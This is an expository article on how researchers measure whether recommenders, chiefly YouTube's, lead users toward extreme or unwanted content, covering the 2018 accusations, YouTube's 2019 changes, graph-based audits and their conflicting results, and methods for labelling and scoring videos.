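# Measuring how recommender systems lead users toward unwanted or extreme content

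## What it means for a recommender to lead someone toward extreme or unwanted content

A recommender is software that picks and orders the items a user sees on a website or app, usually by predicting what that user will watch, click or like. Recommenders choose the videos on YouTube's homepage and TikTok's "For You" feed, and much of what people see on Instagram and X. Since about 2018, journalists, academics and a former YouTube engineer have accused them of leading users, step by step, to extreme or harmful material. Researchers have been studying whether this is true ever since, and much of their disagreement comes from the word "lead", which can mean at least five things.

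### How a recommender works

The process starts with far more items than anyone could browse. YouTube has said publicly that its system sorts through billions of videos. Software first cuts these down to a short list of candidates using quick tests, such as whether a video covers a topic the user has watched before or is popular with people who have similar viewing histories. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who has never watched a jazz video but is recommended one because other people who like the same tennis videos also like jazz.

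For each candidate, the recommender then predicts engagement, which is whatever behaviour the platform counts as success, such as a click, minutes watched, a like or a share. It combines these predictions into a score and sorts the candidates by it. The order depends heavily on how the score weights each prediction. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) recounts that Facebook added emoji reactions to its like button in 2016 and came to count an emoji five times as heavily as a like. Suppose the recommender predicts a 10% chance of a like and no chance of an emoji for a post about a garden, and a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of an angry face for a post about a council scandal. The garden post scores 0.10 and the scandal post scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.19, so the scandal post ranks higher even though a user is less likely to react to it. Critics blamed the weighting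 for spreading misinformation and violent content, and Facebook eventually backed away from it.

The user then watches, skips or complains. The platform adds that response to the user's profile and bases its next predictions on the updated profile. YouTube still works this way, which is why Stegner (2026), in *Stop getting bad YouTube recommendations with 4 simple steps*, advised readers to delete stray views from their watch history. A new video has no history to predict from, so TikTok first shows it to a small number of users and uses their reactions to decide who else should see it.

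YouTube has changed its definition of success more than once. Counting clicks rewarded misleading titles, so in 2012 the company added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It also trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers who don't fill in surveys. YouTube has several recommendation systems, and Meßmer and Degeling point out that the homepage, the search page, autoplay and the list beside the current video are separate products, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

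Each of these measures is a proxy for something harder to observe. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argued that clicks and time spent are only weakly correlated with what users care about, and listed political radicalization among the side effects. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for such concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

### The charge against YouTube

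The best-known version of the accusation dates from 10 March 2018, when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci published "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer" in The New York Times. During the 2016 election campaign, Tufekci had noticed that whatever political material she looked up, YouTube suggested something more extreme. After seeing this happen with right-wing material, she opened a new account and played videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders. According to the Maclean's article *How the internet may be turning us all into radicals*, the suggestions soon included talk of secret government agencies and claims that the United States was behind the September 11 attacks. Outside politics, videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

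Ingram (2018), in *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization*, quoted the central comparison in Tufekci's essay, of YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until its customers' tastes adjust and they ask for more. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise behind the essay unscientific, which is fair, since it was one person trying out accounts and describing what came up. Morris also noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions.

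Guillaume Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommender until he left Google in 2013. In a 2018 interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, he described a team so fixed on watch time that it blamed odd results on the users, reasoning that if the software promoted violent videos, users must be violent. He came to think that the algorithm was a mirror of society but "not a flat mirror". For example, a viewer who believes a video arguing that the media are lying will stop turning to other outlets and spend more time on YouTube. A recommender that maximises watch time will therefore favour the video, even if nobody at the company shares its politics. This argument about incentives gives a reason to expect extreme videos to do well, but it doesn't establish how well they did.

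Chaslot tried to supply the missing numbers with AlgoTransparency, a tool that tracked which videos YouTube recommended from the largest number of channels. In *‘YouTube recommendations are toxic,’ says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019), TNW reports that Google said it could not reproduce the results. Chaslot replied that Google could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends.

Rebecca Lewis's September 2018 report, *Alternative Influence*, often appears beside these two accounts, but it maps guest appearances, not recommendations. Lewis recorded who appeared on whose channel between January 2017 and April 2018, working by hand from video titles and sometimes the videos themselves, and added each guest's own channel to the list. The list covered about 65 political personalities on 81 channels, from mainstream conservatives and libertarians to open white nationalists. The psychologist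 Jordan Peterson and the white nationalist Richard Spencer had never appeared together, but both had appeared with the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, so a viewer could get from one to the other in two steps. Because these links came from people inviting each other, viewers could follow them even with every recommendation switched off. Lewis pressed this point in a 2020 article, which the Social Science Research Council lists as *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*.

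YouTube responded to the criticism in January 2019 with *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube*. It said it would begin recommending less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and less content that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the September 11 attacks. The company expected the change to affect less than 1% of videos. They would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. Human evaluators would judge a sample, and software trained on their judgements would assess the rest, at first only in the United States. Chaslot called the change a historic victory, Tubefilter reported in *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube’s Decision To Stop Recommending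 Conspiracy* (2019). In *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side*, for Scientific American, Tufekci welcomed the response but held that the problem was "deep and structural", because the business still rewarded whatever people watched most.

YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that by June, American views of such content from recommendations had fallen by more than 50%. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported more than 30 changes and an average fall of 70% in watch time, comparing four weeks in September and October with the start of the year. That figure covers only recommendations from channels the viewer does not subscribe to, and YouTube did not say how many hours of watch time it started from. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, objected in *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work* that nobody outside YouTube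 could check any of these claims. Still, the recommender did change during 2019, so recommendations that researchers recorded before then came from a system that is no longer in use.

### Five claims in one

The accusation has outlived that system. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a teaching text, tells students that recommendation algorithms "have been shown to suck people" down the rabbit hole and into vortices of radical content. Sentences like this one bundle together several claims, any of which could be true without the others:

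1. A user can reach extreme items by following recommendations.
2. The recommender shows extreme items often.
3. The recommender shows the same user more and more of them over time.
4. Users watch them.
5. Users come to prefer them.

Researchers can test whether extreme items are reachable without studying any users. They record which videos a site recommends beside which others, then look for a path from an ordinary video to an extreme one and count the steps. The first researchers to test the claim that recommenders lead people to extreme content did roughly this, mapping recommendations as a graph. They had little earlier work to build on. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, one such study announced by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, described the evidence up to then as "mostly anecdotal". A reader in a large public library can also get from the cookery shelf to *Mein Kampf*,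 so the existence of a path is only weak evidence that a recommender leads people to extreme content.

Exposure share measures how often the recommender shows such items, as a fraction of all the items it shows a user. Calculating it takes a record of everything the user was shown, including the items they ignored, because the denominator counts them all. To test the claim that a user sees "more and more" of these items, the researcher needs the same record for the same user at several dates. A rising share would establish drift, a gradual change in the mix, but not its cause. The user may have picked up a new interest from a friend, and the recommender may only have responded to it. The researcher therefore also needs a counterfactual, meaning what the same user would have seen if they had behaved differently or used another recommender.

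Measuring what a recommender leads people to watch requires logs of what they played, for how long, and how they got there. The route matters because someone might reach a conspiracy video through a link in a group chat rather than a recommendation.

Preference is the hardest of the five to observe. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, distinguish what the platform shows, what users engage with and what users think, and argue that the last must be measured separately. People watch things they dislike or disagree with, so a viewing log can't be used as a record of their opinions. To test for a suspected push toward violent extremism, they propose changing what some users see and giving all of them a questionnaire such as the Sympathy for Violent Radicalization Scale. If the answers then differ between those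 users and the rest, the recommendations have changed what users prefer, which is called an induced preference shift. Tufekci assumes such a shift in her restaurant analogy, where the diners' tastes adjust, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that recommenders have an incentive to produce one.

Stray and colleagues add that the designers of a recommender directly control only one link in this chain, the one from what users engage with to what the platform shows next. The other links depend on human psychology and everything else in a person's life. A platform could therefore show a great deal of extreme material and still have little effect on anyone's opinions, and a researcher who has measured only the feed cannot tell whether opinions changed.

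### More of the same, or more extreme

"Rabbit hole" is also ambiguous, because many researchers use it for either repetition or escalation. Repetition means that the recommendations go deeper into one kind of content and stay there. In its 2019 announcement, YouTube acknowledged complaints of this kind from people who had watched a single snickerdoodle recipe and then got endless cookie videos. Escalation means that the recommendations drift toward more extreme items, as when jogging videos lead to videos about ultramarathons. Most of the public alarm is about escalation. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) uses "rabbit hole" only for recommendations that stay close to what the user is already watching, and "radicalization pathway" for those that grow increasingly extreme.

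Repetition and escalation show up differently in data. Suppose someone scores videos from 0 (mild) to 10 (extreme), and a user's recommendations in January score 2, 4 and 6. If the recommendations in June score 4, 4 and 4, the average is still 4 but the spread is gone, which is repetition. If they score 5, 7 and 9, the spread is unchanged but the average has risen to 7, which is escalation. A study needs to measure both the spread and the average to detect both patterns.

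### Extreme and unwanted

Measuring whether a recommender leads people toward extreme videos requires someone to decide which videos are extreme, and that person usually isn't the viewer. On YouTube, up to nine evaluators judge whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. Their "borderline" category includes quack medicine as well as political extremism. The viewer decides whether a video is unwanted, and can say so when asked or through a deliberate signal such as clicking "not interested".

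Borderline content is sometimes wanted. In its explanation of its recommender, YouTube wrote that some viewers report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the earth is flat. Content can also be harmless and unwanted, like the twentieth cookie video. The late-night viewing that the explanation's author regrets is another example, at least if the author had said so when asked, even though the watch-time log would have recorded it as a success.

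The distinction matters for remedies as well as for measurement. Chaslot suggested in 2018 that extreme content would do worse if YouTube asked people whether a video had helped them in their lives. That may well be right for viewers who come across such videos by chance and dislike them. But asking wouldn't help with flat-earthers who are satisfied with what they watch, and YouTube gives this case as its reason for letting the evaluators' judgements override satisfaction scores.

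### One viewer

Imagine a man called Gareth who uses YouTube for home brewing and one day looks up a clip about fuel tax. He could reach a video claiming that a secret committee runs the treasury by following three recommendations in a row from that clip, but he never does. That week YouTube shows him 300 recommendations, of which 3 are clearly extreme, an exposure share of 1%. He watches a few more tax videos, and ten weeks later 18 of his 300 weekly recommendations are extreme, a share of 6%. He has opened one of the 18 and closed it after half a minute.

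Then his brother-in-law sends him a link to a channel about the secret committee, and Gareth spends four evenings watching it. His viewing log now looks alarming, though no recommendation led him to the channel. If asked, he would say that the channel is rubbish and that he watched it to prepare for the argument he expects at Christmas. He would rather remove from his feed the football that his nephew watched on his account.

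A single extreme video could also persuade him even if the share stayed at 1% all year and he watched hardly any such videos. Neither the measures of his feed nor his log would show a problem. Stray and colleagues raise the more general possibility that effects that are small for most users may be much larger for a few, and studies that report averages could miss them.

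## Mapping recommendations as a graph, 2015 to 2020

Researchers looked for routes like the one from Gareth's fuel-tax clip to the secret committee by building a recommendation graph, in which each video or channel is a point and each recommendation is an arrow between points.

### Building the graph

*A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems* (Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2019) mapped film recommendations on IMDb, Google Play and Netflix's DVD rental service. On each site, a crawler, which is a program that visits web pages and copies their contents, started from one film. It recorded every recommendation on that film's page, added any new films to a queue, and repeated this for each film until the queue was empty. The resulting IMDb graph had 172,582 films and about 1.46 million arrows, each pointing from a film to one recommended on its page. The method's main appeal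 is that it needs no help from the company that runs the site.

Nobody outside the company could crawl all of YouTube, so researchers mapping its political channels had to decide where to start and when to stop. They picked seed channels, often from lists compiled by journalists or campaign groups, and had a crawler follow recommendations outward for one or two steps. People then watched a little of each channel the crawler found and labeled it. The crawler collected the recommendations again, often many times, because the list beside a video changes from one visit to the next. If 30 of the 100 recommendations from channel A led to channel B, the arrow from A to B got a weight of 0.3. Recommendations that led off the map all went to a single point called "Other".

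These choices limit what the map can show. Researchers who start from a list of far-right channels will get a detailed map of the far right, and they can't find a path to a left-wing channel if they never label one.

### Two clicks away, and 1.4% of views

Suppose the labellers have sorted videos into mainstream, gateway and extreme, where "gateway" means political commentary that is edgier than the evening news but not itself extreme. The recommendations turn out like this:

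| From | To mainstream | To gateway | To extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Gateway | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Extreme | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Some extreme videos appear beside gateway videos, but none appear beside mainstream ones, so the shortest path from mainstream to extreme is two clicks. That number does not depend on the weights, so it would still be two if only one gateway recommendation in a million led to an extreme video.

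A random walk does use the weights, by simulating a viewer who picks a recommendation at random on each page but chooses heavier arrows more often. Starting from a mainstream video, this viewer has a 10% chance of clicking through to a gateway video and then a 5% chance of going on to an extreme one, so the chance of reaching an extreme video in two clicks is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Longer routes raise the chance of having met at least one extreme video to 1.2% by the third click, 2.0% by the fourth and 2.8% by the fifth. For a viewer who starts from a gateway video, the chance within five clicks is about 11%, so the result depends heavily on the starting point.

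After thousands of clicks, the share of views in each category is steady and no longer depends on where the walk started. The walk must then enter the extreme category as often as it leaves. Five percent of gateway views lead to extreme content and 60% of extreme views lead away from it, so the extreme share must be one twelfth of the gateway share. The full calculation gives 81% mainstream, 17% gateway and 1.4% extreme. A journalist could truthfully write either that extreme content on this site is two clicks from the news or that it makes up 1.4% of what people watch if they only follow recommendations.

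People also find items by searching or opening links from friends, so Dash and colleagues give their simulated viewer a fixed chance of jumping to an unrelated item at every step. If one click in five takes the viewer in the example back to a mainstream video, the chance of meeting extreme content within five clicks falls from 2.8% to 1.7%. On the film sites, the variety of genres a simulated viewer met rose quickly as jumps became more likely, then levelled off. Dash and colleagues also simulated 1,100 viewers and measured how far their viewing diverged by genre. It diverged least under IMDb's recommendations and most under Google Play's.

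Net flow counts the recommendations going each way between two categories, weighted by views, and subtracts one from the other. Suppose gateway videos get 1,000 views and extreme videos 100, with one recommendation per view. The extreme category receives 50 recommendations from gateway videos and sends out 60 (40 to gateway and 20 to mainstream), so it loses 10 overall. If its audience halves to 50 views, it still receives 50 but sends out only 30, so it gains 20, although the recommender has not changed. A category whose audience mostly arrives by other routes, such as subscriptions or outside links, will therefore tend to have a net loss, which makes the recommender appear to steer viewers away from it.

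### Early maps

Work on the extreme right began in 2015, three years before Tufekci's essay, when Derek O'Callaghan and four colleagues published *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole*. They started from YouTube channels that appeared in a collection of extreme-right tweets. According to Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, O'Callaghan's team simulated a simple recommender that used the channels' descriptive data. It relied on non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that reduces a large table of numbers to a few topics and scores every channel on each of them. Extreme-right topics clustered together, so a viewer of one such channel would be recommended others like it. O'Callaghan and colleagues warned of "immersion within an ideological bubble" (quoted in Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, 2023). The "rabbit hole" in their title therefore refers to being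 recommended more of the same. Their result applies to people who already watch extreme-right channels and doesn't show how anyone reaches them from unrelated videos, such as ones about jogging.

Chaslot crawled YouTube on the eve of the 2016 American election. In a post quoted by The Markup, Chaslot reported that more than 80% of the recommended videos favoured Donald Trump, whether the search began with "Trump" or "Clinton". This figure is the share of recommendations that favoured one political side in one week, and those videos were not necessarily extreme.

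### 349 channels and 72 million comments

Ribeiro and colleagues combined a recommendation graph with a record of what real people had done. They studied three groups of channels that they considered increasingly extreme. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. Alt-lite YouTubers deny being white supremacists but flirt with ideas associated with white supremacy. Alt-right YouTubers openly promote such ideas, including a whites-only state.

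The researchers took their seed channels from an unofficial list of Intellectual Dark Web members, a report by the Anti-Defamation League and Lewis's *Alternative Influence*. They added channels through keyword searches and then followed links between channels for two more steps. Two of them watched at least five minutes of each channel before labelling it. They agreed about 76% of the time and discussed the rest. They reserved the Alt-right label for the most extreme channels and labelled borderline cases between the Intellectual Dark Web and the Alt-lite as Alt-lite. The full collection included 68 media channels for comparison, such as Vox, GQ and the Guardian, and contained 349 channels, 330,925 videos and 72 million comments by almost 6 million people.

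Ribeiro and colleagues tracked people over the years through their public comments, because viewing histories are private. They identified everyone who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in a given period, then looked for the same people later. The 2017 group had 1.25 million people. Of those the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000, had commented on at least one Alt-right video. That is about 5% of the full 2017 group. People who had previously commented only on the media channels were much less likely to comment on Alt-right videos. About 4% of them commented on one or two, compared with roughly 8% of the Alt-lite and Intellectual Dark Web commenters, and less than 1% commented on three or more, compared with 3% to 4%.

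Ribeiro and colleagues also traced back the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018. Between 38% and 45% of them, depending on how many such videos they had commented on, had belonged to one of the earlier Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web groups. Only 4% to 6% had started with the media channels. About three times as many came from the Alt-lite as from the Intellectual Dark Web.

This is good evidence that people moved but much weaker evidence about why, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who already likes combative right-wing commentary is more likely than a GQ reader to try a more extreme version, with or without a recommender. The comments don't show how the person reached the video. The researchers also didn't count people who moved from the Alt-right back to milder channels, so their figures can't show whether the Alt-right gained more people than it lost.

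The researchers built two graphs from recommendations collected between May and July 2019. One used 14,283 channel recommendations, collected over 22 rounds of crawling, that YouTube displayed on each channel's page. The other used 2,474,044 video recommendations, collected over 19 rounds. The crawler connected through seven locations in four countries and never logged in. The researchers then simulated 10,000 five-step walks from each starting group, beginning more often at channels with more subscribers. The table gives the chance that a walk reached at least one channel in the target group.

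| Walk | Channel recommendations | Video recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite to Alt-right | about 4% | about 0.05% |
| Intellectual Dark Web to Alt-lite | about 25% | about 7% |
| Media to Intellectual Dark Web | about 2.5% | about 4.5% |
| Media to Alt-lite | just under 1% | about 1.5% |

A random walk that started at an Alt-lite channel and followed channel recommendations reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, it did so about once in 2,000. Even that figure overstates the risk, because more than 75% of the video recommendations from every group led outside the mapped groups, and the researchers didn't let the video walk follow them. A real viewer picking at random would usually have left the mapped groups after a click or two. The channel walk ended when it reached a channel outside those groups, labeled "Other", so Ribeiro and colleagues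 trusted the channel results more. But viewers saw channel recommendations only if they visited a channel's page, while video recommendations appeared next to everything they watched.

The graph gives little evidence that YouTube's ordinary video recommendations led people to the Alt-right in mid-2019. Ribeiro and colleagues made no strong claim that they did. They noted that recommendations based on a user's history could look completely different, and that YouTube might have promoted such videos more widely in the past. The latter is plausible because YouTube had announced a change in how it handled borderline content in January 2019.

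### The reply from Ledwich and Zaitsev

In December 2019, Mark Ledwich, an Australian software engineer, and Anna Zaitsev, a researcher at Berkeley, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote in *Algorithmic Extremism* that YouTube's recommender "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

The study covered 816 channels, each of which generally had more than 10,000 subscribers and devoted at least 30% of its output to politics or cultural commentary. The two authors and a volunteer labelled the channels, each watching more than 60 hours of video on average. They chose from 18 tags, ranging from "Socialist" to "White Identitarian", and a tag counted only if a majority agreed on it. The authors then merged the tags into broader groups.

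Only YouTube knows how often it has shown a recommendation, so Ledwich and Zaitsev estimated the number. They multiplied the share of video A's recommendations that led to video B by A's views, then by ten, because they counted ten recommendations beside each video. If a fifth of A's recommendations lead to B and A has 1,000 views, the estimate is 0.2 × 1,000 × 10 = 2,000 impressions. They added up these estimates across channels to get the net flow between groups.

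On balance, recommendations led toward large media companies. Viewers of conspiracy channels got 5.5 million more recommendations for "Partisan Right" videos than Partisan Right viewers got for conspiracy videos, and Fox News received over half of the recommendations that led into the Partisan Right group. The 37 White Identitarian channels received almost no recommendations from any group. Recommendations also favored large media companies over independent left-wing channels. Viewers of "Social Justice" channels got 5.9 million more recommendations for the "Partisan Left", a group that includes CNN, than Partisan Left viewers got for Social Justice channels.

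Ledwich and Zaitsev tested four claims against these flows. They found partial support for the claim that recommendations keep viewers of radical content watching similar content. They rejected the claims that YouTube favours the right, that it exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise see, and that it leads viewers of mainstream channels to the extreme right.

Their flows are fairly convincing about who benefited from anonymous recommendations in 2019, but "actively discourages" is harder to justify. As the example with 100 and 50 views shows, a group can lose on net flow because its audience comes from elsewhere, and these estimates factor in audience. The near absence of recommendations for White Identitarian channels is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on subtracting one flow from another.

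### Why the two studies differ

Researchers still cite the two studies as conflicting. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) credits the first with showing how recommendations could lead users toward extremist content, and the second with finding that the recommender favoured mainstream media. Their findings on video recommendations in 2019 are closer than this suggests, because both found very few that led to the most extreme channels. Their larger disagreements come from differences in what they counted.

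The maps differ partly because they label channels differently. Ribeiro and colleagues put Joe Rogan in the Intellectual Dark Web and Carl Benjamin, who broadcasts as Sargon of Akkad, in the Alt-lite, so a recommendation from Rogan to Benjamin counts as a step toward the extreme. Ledwich and Zaitsev tagged both as "Anti-SJW", for critics of "social justice warriors", so under their tags the same recommendation need not count as such a step. They also included hundreds of mainstream and left-wing channels that Ribeiro's team left out, so many recommendations that fall under "Other" on Ribeiro's map would lead to labeled channels on theirs.

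Ribeiro and colleagues also asked what happens to a person who is already at a certain point in the graph, while Ledwich and Zaitsev added up traffic across the whole site, where the biggest channels dominate the totals. A recommender could send nearly everyone to Fox News and CNN and still lead a few thousand people to the Alt-right.

Ledwich and Zaitsev objected in particular to the use of comments. They noted that Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only 10,000 comments, and that people comment on videos they hate. Ribeiro's team had checked 900 random comments from the three groups and found only 5 that criticised the video, which mostly answers the second objection. They could answer the first by pointing out that commenting was far more common on Alt-right channels, with nearly one comment for every five views in 2018, but the people who comment may still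 not be typical of the people who watch. CJR's *The YouTube ‘radicalization engine’ debate continues* (2020) reports an interview in which Virgílio Almeida, one of Ribeiro's co-authors, stood by the finding that users "consistently migrate" toward more extreme content.

The most prominent criticism of Ledwich and Zaitsev's study was that their crawler had no viewing history. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying YouTube radicalization with students, thought this made the design worthless. According to Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization*, Tufekci wrote, "LOL to anyone pretending to study recommendation algorithms without being logged in." Tubefilter (2019) claimed that the algorithm could not lead an anonymous user to increasingly radical content. That can't be quite right, because Ribeiro's crawler was also anonymous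 and found routes from the Alt-lite to the Alt-right.

Ledwich and Zaitsev had anticipated the objection to using anonymous data. They wrote that it would be counter-intuitive for YouTube to use vastly different criteria for people with and without accounts. In a later post they cited "real-world feedback" from conspiracy theorists, who complained that YouTube was sending their traffic to Fox News. Ledwich also told CJR that much of the research on the other side relied on anonymous data too. That is true, and it fairly answers anyone who accepted Ribeiro's walks while dismissing Ledwich and Zaitsev's flows, but it doesn't make their conclusion sound. A path that a crawler finds without any watch history exists for at least some visitors, but a person who has watched six months of conspiracy videos may still get a path that the crawler didn't find.

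In *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, McCann rewrote the paper's abstract so that it applied only to users who are new to YouTube and have no viewing history, which seems the right compromise. Ribeiro's commenters had accounts and, in many cases, years of viewing, so part of the gap between the two studies may reflect the difference between established users and a browser with no history.

### What happens when the walker has a memory

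A random walk on a graph assumes that the next recommendation depends only on the current page. Le Merrer and colleagues studied the case where it also depends on earlier views. In their model, the chance that the recommender suggests a video of type B equals the fraction of the user's last ten videos that were type B, and the user always watches the suggested video.

Le Merrer and colleagues simulated 100 users and a catalogue of 1,000 videos, 100 of them type B. Each user started with ten videos chosen at random. Thirty-one users had no B videos at the start, so the recommender never showed them any. The rest saw a mixture for a while, but in the model every user eventually gets either only B or no B at all. This is a rabbit hole in the sense of repetition, and it appears even though the recommender has no preference for B. The expected share of B views stays at 10%, the same as in the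 catalogue, but in the end about one user in ten watches only B.

The model is an extreme case because real users don't accept every recommendation. To see how YouTube behaved, the team ran automated browsers in February and March 2022 and collected more than 16 million recommendations. When browsers watched children's videos, the share of children's content on their homepages rose from about 6% to 58%, with nearly all of the increase coming within the first three videos. The researchers then started 5,438 walks from popular channels in Ribeiro's categories and from children's channels. Autoplay chose each later video until the browser had watched five.

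They compared the recommendations at the end of these walks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists contain the same videos in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. Clustering software with no access to the labels sorted the channels into three groups, which matched children's, media and right-wing channels with 88% agreement. It did less well at separating the Intellectual Dark Web, the Alt-lite and the Alt-right from one another, which suggests that in 2022 their recommendations were more like those of a single group than of three increasingly extreme ones.

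Walks that started from an Alt-right channel didn't reliably leave the mainstream, either. A walk had left the mainstream once its recommendations no longer resembled those a brand-new visitor gets. After two videos, only about 45% of the walks from the channel The Golden One had done so, compared with nearly all the walks from children's videos after one. Le Merrer and colleagues suspect that YouTube was avoiding extreme videos when it chose what to autoplay, but they couldn't confirm this from outside the company.

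### Audits that contradict each other

In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) argue that audits contradict each other partly because of the methods researchers use. They give Ribeiro's study and Ledwich and Zaitsev's as an example. They ran automated browsers in matched groups, changing one setting at a time. Each browser watched 32 videos to build up a history, then opened a "seed" video and followed recommendations for ten steps.

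The seed video affected recommendations more than the watch history did. Among browsers with a history of fringe videos, switching from a fringe seed to a popular one raised the average views of the recommended videos from 1.7 million to 4.9 million. Recommendations after the first video averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth step averaged only 6.0 million and came from a narrower range of channels. A team that stopped after one click would therefore report that the recommender favored popular videos, while a team that studied the same recommender in the same week but continued for ten clicks would report a shift toward niche ones.

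Some settings made no measurable difference, including whether the browser watched all of a video or only a tenth of it, and whether it was logged into an account or only kept YouTube's cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning visitor. Tufekci was right in 2019 that the anonymous crawls were missing something, but it was the viewing history, which a browser can build up without logging in. The strong effect of the current video partly supports Ledwich and Zaitsev, since their crawler did capture that part of the process. But Chandio and colleagues measured popularity, variety and topic, not extremity, so their experiment can't show which of the two earlier teams was closer to the truth about radicalization.

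### Why crawling became harder

The early maps took little effort to make because the recommendation lists were easy to collect. Software could request the videos related to any given video through YouTube's data interface, and a simple program could also copy the recommendations from the text of a web page. Neither method required anyone to play a video. YouTube has since withdrawn the related-videos request. Le Merrer and colleagues note that by 2022 copying the page text no longer worked either, because the recommendations appeared only in a browser that ran the page's scripts. Chandio and colleagues also had to use a full browser, since the official interface didn't supply recommendations.

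A browser is slower, and each page it opens can alter the next list of recommendations. A researcher therefore can't go back and try another branch as if the first had never been opened, and every route needs a fresh browser with an identical history. Chandio and colleagues followed five routes in each of their maps. They collected at least 40 recommendations per video. With 40 per video, a complete map ten clicks deep would have 40 to the power of 10 routes, or about ten thousand trillion.

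## Measuring how far apart two videos are, and how extreme

A recommendation graph shows which videos a site recommends together, but not whether the next video is more extreme than the last. That judgement depends on how researchers label the channels, as with Joe Rogan and Carl Benjamin. Detecting drift or escalation requires a scale to place videos on. Researchers first built these scales by hand, then from the habits of people who share videos, and more recently with software that analyses the videos themselves.

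### Labels chosen by people

Ribeiro and colleagues sorted channels into communities because people disagree about what counts as "hateful" or "extreme". Their labellers classed channels that promoted civic nationalism as Alt-lite and those that promoted racial nationalism as Alt-right. The researchers treated growing consumption of Alt-right videos as a sign of radicalization, partly because the perpetrators of attacks such as the Christchurch mosque shooting had invoked the same ideas.

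Labels like these put categories in order but don't measure the distances between them, so they can't be used to tell whether the Alt-lite is closer to the Intellectual Dark Web or to the Alt-right. Each label also applies to everything a channel has posted. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that most of the early videos on The Golden One, one of the most viewed Alt-right channels, were about working out or video games. A viewer who found an old weightlifting video there would count as having reached the Alt-right.

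Researchers usually validate hand labels by having several people label the same items and measuring how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead when a label is rare. If two people each call 5% of channels extreme, picking at random, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of channels, nearly always because neither of them picked the channel. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

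κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two random pickers.

Ledwich and Zaitsev had this problem with their own labels. They used the intraclass correlation, a related statistic that also reaches 1 when labellers agree perfectly. Their three labellers agreed very often on most tags, but the correlation was low for "Provocateur", "Revolutionary" and "Anti-Whiteness". They treated anything under 0.4 as less than fair. They thought the labellers had hesitated to use such strong tags without consistent evidence. This is a concern for any study of extremism, because such studies depend more on the strong tags than on the mild ones.

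### Scores from the people who share a video

Hand labels can't keep up with a site the size of YouTube, and few teams have labelled single videos rather than channels. For a 2023 audit, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, scored each video by who had shared it on Twitter. They assumed that people mostly follow politicians and commentators they agree with. For each video, they found the people who had tweeted about it and checked which of a fixed list of partisan accounts, or "landmarks", those people followed. With R landmarks on the right and L on the left,

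slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video whose sharers follow 30 right-wing landmarks and 10 left-wing ones scores (30 − 10) / 40 = 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the team divided that range into five equal bands from "very left" to "very right", so this video falls in the "right" band. They scored only videos with more than 12 landmarks.

As one check on the method, an earlier version of the work, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues' *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), averaged the scores of each channel's 100 most popular videos, ranked the channels from left to right and compared the result with an existing ranking of the same outlets' Twitter accounts. The rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. However, the other ranking also relied on who follows whom on Twitter, so the two could share the same mistakes, and agreement between averages over 100 videos is weak evidence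 that any one score is accurate. Scoring single videos still picked up differences that a channel label would miss. CNN's scores were widely spread, and some of its anti-Obama or pro-Trump videos were scored as right-wing.

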